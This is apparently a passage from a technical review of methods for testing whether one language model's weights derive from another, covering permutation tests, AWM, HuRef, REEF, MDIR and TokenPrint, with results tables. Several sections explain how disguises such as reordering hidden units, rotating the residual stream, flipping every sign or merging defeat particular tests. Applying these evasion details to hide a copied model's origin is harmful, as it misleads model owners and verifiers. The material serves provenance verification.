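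A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, so chance rarely moves r further than about 0.03 from zero. If further training has changed a layer so much that only 5% of its units still pair with their own counterparts and the rest pair at random, r is about 0.05 and p is below one in ten million. A single layer can therefore provide very strong evidence that two models were not trained independently, even if most of its units are no longer recognisable.

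The test then combines the layers' p-values using Fisher's method. Each layer's hidden units have their own order, so if the models are independent, the pairings in different layers are also independent of each other. The statistic −2 Σ ln p, summed over L layers, then follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If each of 32 layers gives an unremarkable p = 0.2, the combined p-value is about 0.0015.

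Zhu and colleagues also run a version of the test that pairs hidden units by their activations instead of their up-projection rows. This version is valid for any input, and they use random token sequences.

### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs are related and 141 are independent. With weight distance and T = 99, every related pair got a p-value of 0.01. Both rank-correlation versions gave p-values below 2.2 × 10^−308, the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can store at full precision, even for Llemma, despite its long further training. For four independent models compared with Llama 2, the same versions gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

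Twelve of the 21 models belong to the Llama 2 family, which accounts for 66 of the 69 related pairs. The perfect detection rate therefore comes mostly from one family. One result on larger models also supports the test. The up-row version linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B with a p-value again below 2.2 × 10^−308, while Llama 3.1 70B got 0.57.

Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite rejected weight distance as an indicator that two models are related, because some related models are further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the permutation test solves this by putting the distances on a common scale. This is plausible because the test compares each pair only with shuffled versions of itself, and shuffling doesn't change the size of the weights.

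### Why reordering the suspect defeats the test

Suppose someone fine-tunes the four-unit model and then reorders its hidden units, so that the correct pairing is (3, 1, 4, 2). The cosine similarities are still close to 1, and the assignment step pairs every unit correctly. But the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The test gives no evidence of a relation because r depends only on the order of the matched units.

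The theorem limits false positives, so it doesn't rule out false negatives, in which a disguised derivative gets a high p-value. A high p-value is therefore no evidence of independence if someone may have rearranged the suspect model's weights. Rotating the residual stream also defeats the version of the test that uses up-projection rows, because the rotated rows no longer resemble the originals and the test pairs them at random.

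### Comparing two pairings

Zhu and colleagues' robust test replaces the original order with a second pairing. In the feed-forward block D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), each hidden unit has a gate value from Gx and an up value from Ux. The test proceeds as follows:

- Run both models on the same text. Zhu and colleagues use WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
- In each layer, record every hidden unit's gate value and up value at each token, which gives two lists of numbers per unit.
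- Pair the units of the two models by the cosine similarity of their gate lists.
- Pair them again, using only their up lists.
- Compute the rank correlation between the two pairings, convert it to a p-value, and combine the layers with Fisher's method.

Anyone who reorders the gate rows has to reorder the up rows in the same way, or the block will multiply the wrong values together. In the four-unit example, the gate pairing and the up pairing are both (3, 1, 4, 2), so their correlation is 1. For independent models, there is no obvious reason for the two pairings to agree.

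Using activations also means the verifier doesn't have to estimate rotations of the residual stream. If someone rotates the stream, changes the norm gains and adjusts the neighbouring matrices to compensate, Gx and Ux stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate the rotation by least squares, but found that the fit also aligned independent models.

The method was tested on three models disguised with all the listed changes, including a rotated stream, new gains and reordered hidden units. In the table, "≈ 0" means below 2.2 × 10^−308.

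| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Rank test, up rows | Rank test, activations | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| First Llama (independent) | 0.595 | 0.253 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.941 |
| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.357 | 0.703 | 0.286 |
| Llama 2 7B, disguised | 0.517 | 0.323 | ≈ 0 |
| Vicuna 1.5, disguised | 0.688 | 0.857 | ≈ 0 |
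| Nous-Hermes, disguised | 0.772 | 0.240 | ≈ 0 |

The three disguised models look independent of Llama 2 in both rank tests, but the robust test links all three to it. HuRef's products also failed on these models.

#### Sign flips

The published test uses ordinary cosine similarity, so it does not account for sign changes. A hidden unit's up row and down column can change sign together without affecting the output. The test still pairs the unit's gate rows correctly, but the flipped up row has a similarity of −1 to its true counterpart, the lowest possible value, so the assignment step avoids that pair.

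Flipping half the units in a layer wouldn't help an evader much, because the other half would still pair correctly, so r would be about 0.5 and p would still be tiny. Flipping all of them should bring r close to zero. The evader would have to do this in every layer, since one unchanged layer is enough to make the combined p-value tiny, but flipping every layer takes little effort.

Zhu and colleagues' list of changes includes multiplying a layer's up matrix by any nonzero constant, and a negative constant flips the sign of every unit in the layer. Their success on the disguised models doesn't show that the test withstands negative constants, because the test would succeed if even a few layers had positive ones.

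Taking the absolute value of the cosine, as AWM does for stream coordinates, would fix this, because a flipped unit would then have a similarity of 1 to its counterpart. Only the up pairing needs this change, because the activation function in Llama models means that flipping the gate rows would change the outputs. The modified test would need a new check on independent models, since the existing results apply only to the signed version.

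### What the robust test gives up

The robust test's p-values aren't exact. In the original test, shuffling the reference model's units changes the pairing, so every pairing is equally likely if the models are independent. In the robust test, shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so their agreement stays the same. This lets the test withstand reordering, but it also means that shuffling can't be used to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

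The two pairings could agree even for independent models if the models learn similar features. If both models develop a hidden unit that responds to dates, for example, the two units may have similar gate values and similar up values, so pairing units by either set of values would match them. Agreement on 5% of a layer's units would be enough for a p-value below one in ten million, and combining the layers' p-values with Fisher's method would compound even a slight tendency to agree.

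The two OLMo models trained on the same data are a direct test of this. Their outputs were very similar, with a log divergence between next-token probabilities of −11.81 to −11.03, compared with −10.87 for Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5 (lower means closer agreement). The robust test still didn't clearly link the OLMo models, although its p-value had fallen to 0.027 by 18 billion tokens.

If the fall to 0.027 was the start of a trend, with shared features steadily increasing the agreement, the effect should be strong in models trained on a trillion tokens or more. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and its p-values against the three independent models in the table are 0.049, 0.941 and 0.286. Across all 141 independent pairs, Zhu and colleagues found that the p-values for single layers and for the combined results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be for independent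 models.

That is good evidence, but weaker than 141 separate trials would give. By Zhu and colleagues' count, the models derive from six base models, which form only 15 pairs. If two base models agree by chance, their fine-tunes will tend to agree too. Even 141 separate trials could check error rates only down to about 1%. A robust p-value of 10^−50 is far smaller than any seen for independent models, but it doesn't mean the false positive rate is 10^−50.

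### Retraining a layer from scratch

No list of output-preserving changes is complete, so Zhu and colleagues also tried disguising a model by replacing part of it, which doesn't depend on such a list. They swapped one feed-forward block of Vicuna 1.5 for a block twice as wide, initialized with random weights, and trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old block's outputs on random inputs. They then compared the new block with the corresponding block of Llama 2. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, leaving the others unchanged.

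The robust test still linked the retrained block to Llama 2 in every layer, with p-values from 10^−614 to 10^−26. The weakest result was for layer 31. The new block there had learned its task badly, with a final error of 2.3, compared with about 0.01 or less in almost all the others.

Zhu and colleagues argue that if some unknown change to a block preserves its output and fools the test, retraining should be as likely to arrive at that change as at something close to the original. This makes it less likely that the test is fragile. But the argument concerns what ordinary training tends to find, and an evader can choose a change on purpose, such as flipping every sign. A block trained from random weights would probably give some units the original sign and others the opposite one, which the test can tolerate.

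The experiment also shows that a positive result from the robust test on a single layer can come from imitation as well as inheritance. The new block inherited no weights from the old one, so under the definition used for whole models it is a distilled student. The test still links the two because a gated block that reproduces another's outputs closely enough tends to rebuild the same pairs of gate and up rows.

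This probably makes little difference in a licence dispute. To train a block in this way, a developer needs the original block's outputs, which means running the parent's weights. Ordinary distillation uses only a model's final outputs, so it gives the student no targets for individual blocks. The distinction is still relevant when testing a model from a developer known to have imitated another model's internal layers.

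Zhu and colleagues use the same effect to test models without gated blocks, such as GPT-2. They train a gated substitute for the first feed-forward block of each model, then apply the robust test to the substitutes. The p-value was 3 × 10^−61 for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, and 10^−63 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. Three independent pairs had p-values of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.77. These substitutes also start from separate random weights, so any resemblance comes from what the original blocks compute.

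### How often other methods accuse unrelated models

Most fingerprints produce a similarity score without a p-value, so researchers have to measure their error rates experimentally. Zeng and colleagues collected ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, then compared all 45 pairs in each group, scoring similarity as a percentage.

| Method | Average, 7B pairs | Average, 13B pairs |
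|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| HuRef | 3.56 | 2.17 |
| REEF | 42.47 | 47.44 |

No pair of models scored above 1.5% with AWM, but with REEF many scored above 80% and some above 95%. The REEF paper reported an average of only 22% for models unrelated to Llama 2, so a threshold that works for one reference model and one set of texts may be badly wrong for others.

A method can still identify derivatives when unrelated pairs have a high average score, as long as derivatives always score higher. Zeng and colleagues therefore added 60 related pairs and measured how many of them each method detects while misclassifying at most 1% of the unrelated pairs. Zhang and Goldstein report the same measure on LeaFBench, the benchmark they used to test MDIR. These comparisons also include Intrinsic Fingerprint (also called PDF), which compares the standard deviations of attention matrices across layers,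 and Gradient, which uses statistics of the gradients computed during backpropagation.

| Method | AUROC, Zeng and colleagues | Detected at 1% false positives | AUROC, LeaFBench | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | – | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30.0% | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 0.957 | 75.0% | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 86.7% | 0.994 | 94.3% |
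| AWM | 1.000 | 100% | – | – |
| MDIR | – | – | 1.000 | 100% |

REEF is the weakest of the three methods that appear in both comparisons, even though it withstands more disguises than the other fingerprints. All three do better on LeaFBench, so its pairs are probably easier. Each team ranked its own method first. Neither comparison tests AWM against MDIR or includes any of Zhu and colleagues' tests. The scores are also weak evidence of how well the methods work on disguised suspects, because no model in LeaFBench has changes inside its attention heads.

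With 90 unrelated pairs, a 1% limit allows less than one false positive, so the method must make none. Zero errors in 90 independent trials would still be compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 3%. The pairs come from only 20 models, so the real uncertainty is greater. AWM's lead over REEF is far too large to be an accident, but the data can't show that AWM's false positive rate is as low as one in a thousand.

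Many of AWM's derivatives score about 355 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. One standard deviation is about 0.28 percentage points, so these derivatives have a similarity close to 100%. The corresponding probability would be extremely small if the scores followed a normal distribution, but 90 scores are too few to show how the distribution behaves that far from its centre.

### Calibrating a score on unrelated models

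A verifier can also turn any score into a p-value by computing the same score for models known to be unrelated. Thakur and Khoury compare the reference model with n independently trained models and use the highest score as the threshold. They classify a suspect model as related if it scores above that threshold.

If the suspect is independent and its score comes from the same distribution as the others, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The suspect then exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. This is the smallest p-value the method can give, however far above the threshold the suspect scores.

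Thakur and Khoury's Llama 2 case study used seven unrelated models, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Vicuna's score of 0.996 and Code Llama's 0.336 both get this p-value, even though the highest unrelated score was 0.0004. The gap is strong evidence in practice, but getting a smaller p-value from it requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Without that assumption, a p-value of 0.05 requires 19 unrelated models and 0.01 requires 99. Few architectures have that many, whereas the permutation test gets its 99 comparisons by shuffling a single model.

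The models must also come from separate training runs. Ten fine-tunes of Mistral 7B would all have nearly the same score against Llama 2, because they share most of their weights. They count as roughly one observation, and treating them as ten would give a p-value of 1/11 instead of about 1/2. Thakur and Khoury make the same point about descendants of one root, and warn that a small number of roots can make a threshold look more precise than it is.

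A verifier should also choose calibration models that resemble the suspect. If one company trained both the reference and the suspect from scratch on the same data, and all the calibration models come from other companies, the suspect may score highest for reasons unrelated to ancestry. This matters most for scores that are sensitive to training data, such as REEF's. Models like the OLMo pair would make the best comparison, but few developers train the same model twice.

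Thresholds don't carry over between architectures either. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments on networks of width 48, an unrelated model scored 0.20, 500 times the highest unrelated score in the Llama 2 study. A score of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable for unrelated networks of that size but highly unusual for unrelated models as wide as Llama 2.

### What a tiny p-value rules out

A tiny p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that two models are independent, if the test's assumptions hold. It doesn't measure how much one model inherited from the other. Vicuna and Llemma both have p-values below 2.2 × 10^−308 when tested against Llama 2, although Llemma had far more further training. A model that took only a few layers from another could have a p-value just as small.

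A tiny p-value also doesn't show who copied from whom, because shared ancestry is symmetric. Two models can be related even if neither developer used anyone's trained weights. Zhang and Goldstein count models as related if they began from the same random seed, and so does the definition of weight ancestry used here. Two teams that run the same public training code with its default seed could begin with identical weights. The independence test would then correctly identify their models as related, even though neither team had copied the other.

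If the reference's developer has kept its early checkpoints, the verifier can test whether a shared seed explains the similarity by comparing the suspect with both the initial and the finished weights. A suspect that is much closer to the finished weights has probably inherited the results of training as well. If it is no closer to the finished weights than to the initial ones, a shared seed is a serious alternative, and the verifier would next ask for the suspect's training logs.

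## Models that were trained further, pruned, expanded or merged

A developer who trains a model on another trillion tokens, halves its width or blends it with a second model changes the values of the weights as well as their arrangement. A verifier can't undo these changes with algebra, so the evidence depends on how much of the original structure remains. Pruning and expansion can also move the inherited weights to new positions, so the verifier has to find which parts of the two models correspond.

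### Why long training leaves the old coordinates in place

Zhang and Goldstein explain why inherited structure survives by looking at the directions in which training moves the weights. For example, a hidden unit with no activation function, an up weight u = 2 and a down weight d = 1 turns x into 2x. If a larger output would reduce the loss, gradient descent changes u in proportion to d and d in proportion to u, which moves the pair (u, d) in the direction (1, 2). Raising u and lowering d so that their product stays the same moves the pair in the direction (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2) because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0.

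The same holds for any continuous change to the weights that preserves the model's outputs. Such a change doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient has no component in its direction. Zhang and Goldstein describe the weights by two sets of coordinates, α for the model's position among equivalent arrangements and β for everything that affects its outputs. They argue that α keeps its initial value throughout training because ∂Loss/∂α = 0. A derivative then has nearly the same α as its parent, while independent models differ randomly in α.

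This is slightly too strong even for plain gradient descent, because steps that each have no component along a rotation can still add up to one. A falling cat turns over in a similar way, by changing its shape while its angular momentum stays at zero, and the same constraint applies to weight vectors that follow the gradient of a rotation-invariant loss. A large rotation is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

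The Adam optimiser is a bigger problem because its first step in the example is in the direction (1, 1), which isn't perpendicular to (2, −1), so part of the step only rearranges the weights. The evidence that inherited structure survives Adam is therefore experimental. In LeaFBench, Zhang and Goldstein could set the p-value threshold anywhere from 0.001 to 10^−125,105 without changing any verdict.

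Permutations need a different argument, because no continuous path of equivalent models connects one order of hidden units to another. To swap two units, training would have to move each unit's weights all the way to the other's values, which usually wouldn't lower the loss.

### Sixty derivatives, by operation

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of heavily modified models. They compared 60 derivatives, ten for each of six operations, with their base models, and measured how many standard deviations each pair's score lies from the average for unrelated models. AWM detects all 60 derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives the average distances for AWM and HuRef, then the share of derivatives that three methods detect at that false positive rate.

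| Operation | AWM, standard deviations | HuRef, standard deviations | HuRef detects | Intrinsic Fingerprint detects | REEF detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 354 | 44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 355 | 45 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Adding images, video or audio | 335 | 36 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Upcycling | 288 | 21 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Pruning | 267 | 13 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
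| Continued pretraining | 219 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely affect AWM scores, which have a maximum of about 355. Upcycled and multimodal models also score high, partly because AWM compares only the embedding, query and key weights, whereas upcycling puts most of its new weights in the feed-forward blocks. A developer who kept the feed-forward blocks and trained new attention layers could avoid detection by AWM while still inheriting most of the model.

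HuRef and Intrinsic Fingerprint have their lowest detection rates on models that underwent continued pretraining, and AWM has its lowest average score on them. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, scores 135 standard deviations with AWM and 0.57 with HuRef, and the HuRef score is indistinguishable from that of an unrelated model. The AWM score corresponds to a similarity of about 38% on AWM's percentage scale, compared with at most 1.5% for any unrelated pair.

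The number of tokens doesn't predict the damage well. Zeng and colleagues list 700 billion tokens for both Llemma and Qwen2-Math, but Llemma scores 250 and Qwen2-Math 183. Code Llama, with 520 billion, scores 251. The learning rate probably also matters, since it determines how far each step moves the weights.

#### The hardest case

AWM's lowest score is for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained with the larger model's outputs as targets. Its score of 12 standard deviations corresponds to a similarity of only about 4%. The unrelated models that define the scale all have about 7 or 13 billion parameters, and scores for unrelated models can depend on model width, as Thakur and Khoury found for their own method. A verifier would want scores for unrelated 1-billion-parameter models before relying on a gap between 1.5% and 4%.

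Other evidence also supports the link. Zhang and Goldstein report a p-value of 10^−6,918 for the same pair. In their estimated alignment between the two embedding matrices, the large entries form an irregular line with a slope of about one half, as expected if Meta had kept roughly every second coordinate in the original order. They derived their p-value formula for models of equal width, so the exponent is less certain than the alignment pattern.

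The Sheared LLaMA models, pruned from Llama 2 7B, make it possible to separate the effect of pruning from that of later training. The 2.7-billion-parameter version scores 329 immediately after pruning and 313 after further training. The 1.3-billion-parameter version falls from 318 to 298. In both cases, pruning lowered the score more than the later training did. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell far more, but without a checkpoint from just after its pruning, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that drop came from pruning and how much from later training.

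### Tracing individual layers

A single score for a whole model can obscure how the model was built, so a verifier compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other to find where each layer came from.

Zhu and colleagues compare blocks from two models with their robust test, which pairs hidden units by their gate values and again by their up values, then checks whether the pairings agree. The models can differ in width because each unit's values on a text form a list with one number per token, regardless of width. If one block has fewer hidden units, they pad it with zeros. They count two blocks as matching if the p-value is below 10^−4. Comparing every block of Llama 3.1 8B with every block of Llama 3.2 3B requires 32 × 28 = 896 tests, which should produce about 0.09 false matches if the p-values are accurate.

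MDIR instead uses the value matrices, after aligning the models by their embeddings. The table combines both methods' results, with layers numbered from 1.

| Derivative | Source | Source layers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Llama 3.1 8B | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 16 layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30, 31, 32 |
| Minitron 4B Depth, 16 layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–15 and 32 |
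| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B, 32 layers | Llama 2 7B | All 32 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, 48 layers | Mistral 7B | 1–24, followed by 9–32 |

The list for Llama 3.2 1B comes from Zhang and Goldstein. Zhu and colleagues matched 13 of the model's 16 layers, and all 13 matches agree with the list. MDIR traces the other three to layers 24, 27 and 30, which continue the pattern of keeping every third layer. The agreement on the 13 layers is good evidence because one method uses attention weights and the other uses feed-forward activations.

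The matched hidden units also show how Meta narrowed the feed-forward blocks. Zhu and colleagues compared the first such block of Llama 3.2 3B with that of its source and found that the 8,192 remaining units had been spread across the original 14,336. A verifier who compared the suspect's rows with the first 8,192 rows of the source would have paired most units wrongly.

SOLAR's builders expanded Mistral 7B by stacking two overlapping copies of it, so layers 9 to 24 appear twice. MDIR clearly recovers the arrangement described in their technical report, while REEF produces only a blurred pattern for the same two models. REEF also gives similarities above 0.9 for some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known connection, so it is a poor tool for tracing derivatives.

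#### Parts of a layer

The builders of StripedHyena-Nous-7B may have reused only parts of some Mistral 7B layers, so Zhu and colleagues tested each matrix in StripedHyena's first block separately, using the rank test that depends on row order.

| Matrix | p-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 10^−16 |
| Query | 10^−189 |
| Key | 10^−7 |
| Value | 10^−114 |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| Gate | 0.52 |
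| Up | 0.72 |
| Down | 10^−79 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two models probably share the embeddings and some attention matrices. The gate and up matrices show no relation. The result for the down matrix is odd, because its columns belong to the same hidden units as the gate and up rows, and copied columns would be of little use with unrelated rows. They don't explain this result.

The query and key p-values are also less reliable than those for hidden units, because rows with the same rotary speed may take on similar roles even in independent models. This could affect the key matrix's p-value of 10^−7, but it is unlikely to explain a p-value of 10^−189.

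### Merged models

Merging only works if the parents' weights are in the same arrangement. The two-unit feed-forward block from the earlier example makes this plain. The original and the changed version compute the same function, and both return 1 for the input (1, 2). Averaging their weights gives

- gate rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5)
- up rows (1, 0) and (0, −1)
- down weights (1, 0)

and the averaged block returns 1.5. Averaging combined each hidden unit with a different one.

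A builder who wants to merge two independently trained models first has to reorder or rotate one model's weights to fit the other's. The order-based rank test could then miss the rearranged parent, even though nobody meant to hide it. Two fine-tunes of the same base don't need rearranging, because training leaves both in the base model's coordinates.

An owner could rearrange a model's weights before release to stop others from merging it. The model would work normally, but averaging its weights with those of related models would ruin the result. This protection would be weak against a determined builder, who could align the weights first and then merge them. A verifier therefore can't assume that irregular changes with no engineering purpose were made to hide a parent model.

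#### What averaging does to a score

Suppose a merged matrix is W = λA + (1 − λ)B, where A and B come from independent models, have the same norm and are nearly uncorrelated. Then

cos(W, A) = λ / √(λ² + (1 − λ)²).

An equal merge has a similarity of 0.71 to each parent. If A's share is 20%, its similarity is 0.24.

The signal weakens faster in products of matrices. The product of the merged down and up matrices contains A's product multiplied by λ², along with cross terms that belong to neither parent. The merged product's expected similarity to A's is the square of the figure above, or 0.50 for an equal merge and 0.06 when A's share is 20%. A threshold that suits fine-tuned models could therefore miss a minor parent, even though 0.06 would still be far above 0.0004, the highest score for unrelated models in Thakur and Khoury's Llama 2 study.

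Most merges combine related models, which creates the opposite problem of similarity scores that are all high. Suppose two fine-tunes each differ from their base by an independent change 5% as large as the base weights. Their equal merge has a cosine similarity of about 0.9994 to each fine-tune and also to the base, so these scores can't be used to identify the parents.

The verifier should subtract the base first. If B is now the shared base and the Wᵢ are the candidate parents, a linear merge satisfies

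W − B = Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B),

and least squares estimates the shares λᵢ. In the example, the merge's correction has a similarity of 0.71 to each parent's correction and about 0 to that of an uninvolved fine-tune. There are billions of equations and only a few unknowns, so even a small share should be measurable. The method needs the right candidates, though, and fails if two candidates have nearly parallel corrections. If someone rearranged the merged model, the verifier has to align it with the base before subtracting.

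#### How little has been tested

Thakur and Khoury treat linear merges as partial lineage and report that their block-by-block scores follow the amount of overlap. Their method requires both models to have the same width and number of layers, so it can't be applied to a merge that stacks extra layers.

Merging isn't one of the six operations in Zeng and colleagues' test, but one of their fine-tuned models, LLaMA2-13B-Estopia, appears to be a merge, because its entry lists other models where most entries list datasets. Its similarity to Llama 2 13B is 96.6%, the lowest of the ten models in that group. This suggests that AWM can link a merge of relatives to their common base, but one model is very little evidence, and you can't tell from the score which relatives were merged.

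Merging also undermines a consistency check. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models and found that the relation MDIR detects is transitive, so if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. This should hold for families that only branch. But a merge of two independent models is related to both of them, even though they are unrelated to each other, so a result that isn't transitive may indicate merging rather than an error.

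### Who descends from whom

A verifier with only two models and a symmetric score can't tell which is the parent. With more models, the distances between their weights can at least show the shape of the family tree. Independent changes to the weights are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, so their squared lengths add. Distances of 3 between models A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between A and C are therefore what one would expect if B lies between A and C in the tree, since 3² + 4² = 5².

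The same distances between models A, B and C can fit several histories. B could descend from A and C from B, the order could be reversed, or someone could have fine-tuned B separately to make A and C. Choosing among these histories requires information about where the tree begins, such as a release date or the initial weights.

Some operations leave structural evidence of which model came first. SOLAR contains two versions of 16 Mistral layers, so a model with one version of each, either Mistral 7B or a close relative, must have existed before it. Similarly, the nearly identical experts in an upcycled mixture-of-experts model indicate that it was built from a smaller model. Size alone is weaker evidence, because developers shrink models as well as expand them.

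Methods for recovering direction differ mainly in the data they need. MoTHer reconstructs a family tree, but Thakur and Khoury note that it needs a collection of checkpoints rather than a single pair. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. Neural Lineage identifies a model's parent from a set of candidates, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which someone hiding the model's origin is unlikely to share. Neural Phylogeny is also meant to recover the direction of fine-tuning.

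Shang and colleagues propose a method for a trusted authority that receives both models, together with the claimed parent's initial weights and a set of test inputs. From the parent P, the child C and the initial weights θ₀, the authority builds an artificial model with the weights

θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

The artificial model is meant to hold what fine-tuning removed or altered. The authority converts the responses of the parent, the child and the artificial model into vectors, then checks whether the parent's vector is close to the sum of the other two. If the child is an exact copy, the artificial model is the untrained network, which has no knowledge to add, so the sum should be close to the parent's vector.

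One purpose of the method is to reject false claims of parentage, for example when the owner of a grandparent model claims to have made the direct parent. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, diffusion models and language models. They acknowledge that agreement is necessary for the child to come from the parent but can't prove descent by itself. The method also relies on the platform to keep the initial weights safe, and many existing models have no record of theirs.

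The subtraction would fail if the child had been rearranged. Reordering the hidden units of an exact copy would make θ_P − θ_C nonzero and the artificial model a meaningless mixture. Shang and colleagues name two evasion strategies, pruning and several generations of fine-tuning, and both leave the remaining weights in the parent's coordinates. Family trees built from raw distances have the same weakness, because a reordered model would appear distant from all its relatives. The verifier should therefore first align every model to a common reference.

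Neither of the main groups working on rearranged weights has solved the problem of determining which model descends from which. Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can't yet determine which of two relatives is closer to a third, or what their last common ancestor looked like. They mention Qwen2.5-7B, whose technical report leaves it unclear whether the developers continued training from Qwen2-7B. Zhu and colleagues also leave reconstructing family trees to future work.

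### Rearrangement combined with heavy training

Most experiments test disguises and heavy training separately. Zeng and colleagues disguised five base models without training them further. Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama 2 and two ordinary fine-tunes of it, but not Llemma or Code Llama. In their tokenizer experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained on 12 billion tokens but did not rearrange the weights. Thakur and Khoury combined the two by disguising small networks and then fine-tuning them briefly.

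Algebra is enough to work out many of the cases that haven't been tested. If a developer trains a model heavily and then reorders its residual stream, AWM finds the same pairing of coordinates under new labels, and its score doesn't change. The result of 135 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-Coder therefore also holds for a reordered copy. Sign flips alter only small correction terms in the score. Zhang and Goldstein prove that MDIR's trace also stays the same when someone reorders or positively scales the suspect model's embeddings.

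Zhu and colleagues' robust test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10^−308 for every related pair among their 21 models, including the pairs with Llemma. Rotating Llemma's residual stream or reordering its hidden units wouldn't change the values the test compares, so the result also holds for a copy altered in these ways. Flipping the signs of all the up-projection rows is still a problem for the published version of the test.

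MDIR is less certain to work when a dense rotation is applied after further training. Rotating the suspect rotates MDIR's estimate by exactly the same amount, so undoing the estimated rotation leaves the same error as for the undisguised model. But the evidence then has to come from the layers. Researchers could measure the strength of that evidence by running the layer tests on undisguised models such as Llemma, using the estimated rotation itself instead of the nearest permutation.

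The order of operations also matters for rotations, because Adam trains a rotated model differently from the original. None of these four groups rotated a large model and then trained it for billions of tokens. A first step that needs little compute would be to repeat the tokenizer experiment on a rotated copy of the same small model.

Pruning after a rotation also needs testing. All ten pruned models in Zeng and colleagues' set come from methods that keep a selection of the original coordinates, which AWM can match one by one. After *SliceGPT*'s rotation, each remaining coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones, so AWM can't find one-to-one matches. The robust test should work better, because slicing leaves the hidden units in place and approximately preserves their gate and up values, but how well it works after heavy retraining still has to be tested.

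## Tracing by behaviour, and suspects trained to avoid detection

Rearranging a model's weights without changing its outputs can't affect a test that uses only those outputs. The test also doesn't require the suspect model's weights, so an outsider can run it on a model that a company offers only as a service.

However, outputs are an unreliable guide to ancestry. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, heavy training on code left Code Llama's predictions further from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models' predictions are from each other. The two OLMo models were trained independently but made very similar predictions because they learned from the same text.

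### TokenPrint: the tokens a model finds likely

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 open-weight models whose relationships are publicly documented. They gave each model the same 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded its 20 most probable next tokens. The similarity of two models on one prompt is the number of tokens their lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. If two lists share 10 tokens, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. The score for a pair of models is their average similarity over all prompts.

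Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between one model's list for a prompt and the other model's list for a different prompt.

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
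| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models in the first row are three sizes of Pythia, which have different random initialisations but were trained on the same text in the same order. They score higher than the fine-tunes in the second row, which did inherit weights. But each row has only three pairs, and the correction removes most of the difference. The three fine-tunes, which score 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, were also trained unusually heavily. They are reasoning models that DeepSeek made from other developers' models. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version, a more typical pair, score 0.81.

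Even so, the score can't separate inheritance from shared data. GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B come from different companies and have no known common ancestor, yet they score 0.40, higher than two of the three fine-tunes score with their own bases. RWKV isn't a transformer, so it can't plausibly have inherited Pythia's weights, but it was trained on the same collection of text. Its final outputs resemble Pythia's as much as those of different Pythia sizes resemble each other, with a corrected score of 0.43, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

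TokenPrint is more useful for choosing which models to examine than for proving descent. For each of five DeepSeek reasoning models, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base came first once and second four times. Each time it came second, the top candidate was either another model from the base's developer or another descendant of that developer's models. Wu and colleagues advise against using a fixed threshold to judge individual pairs, and they don't offer the score as proof on its own. A verifier could use the ranking to pick a few candidates, then compare their weights with the suspect's.

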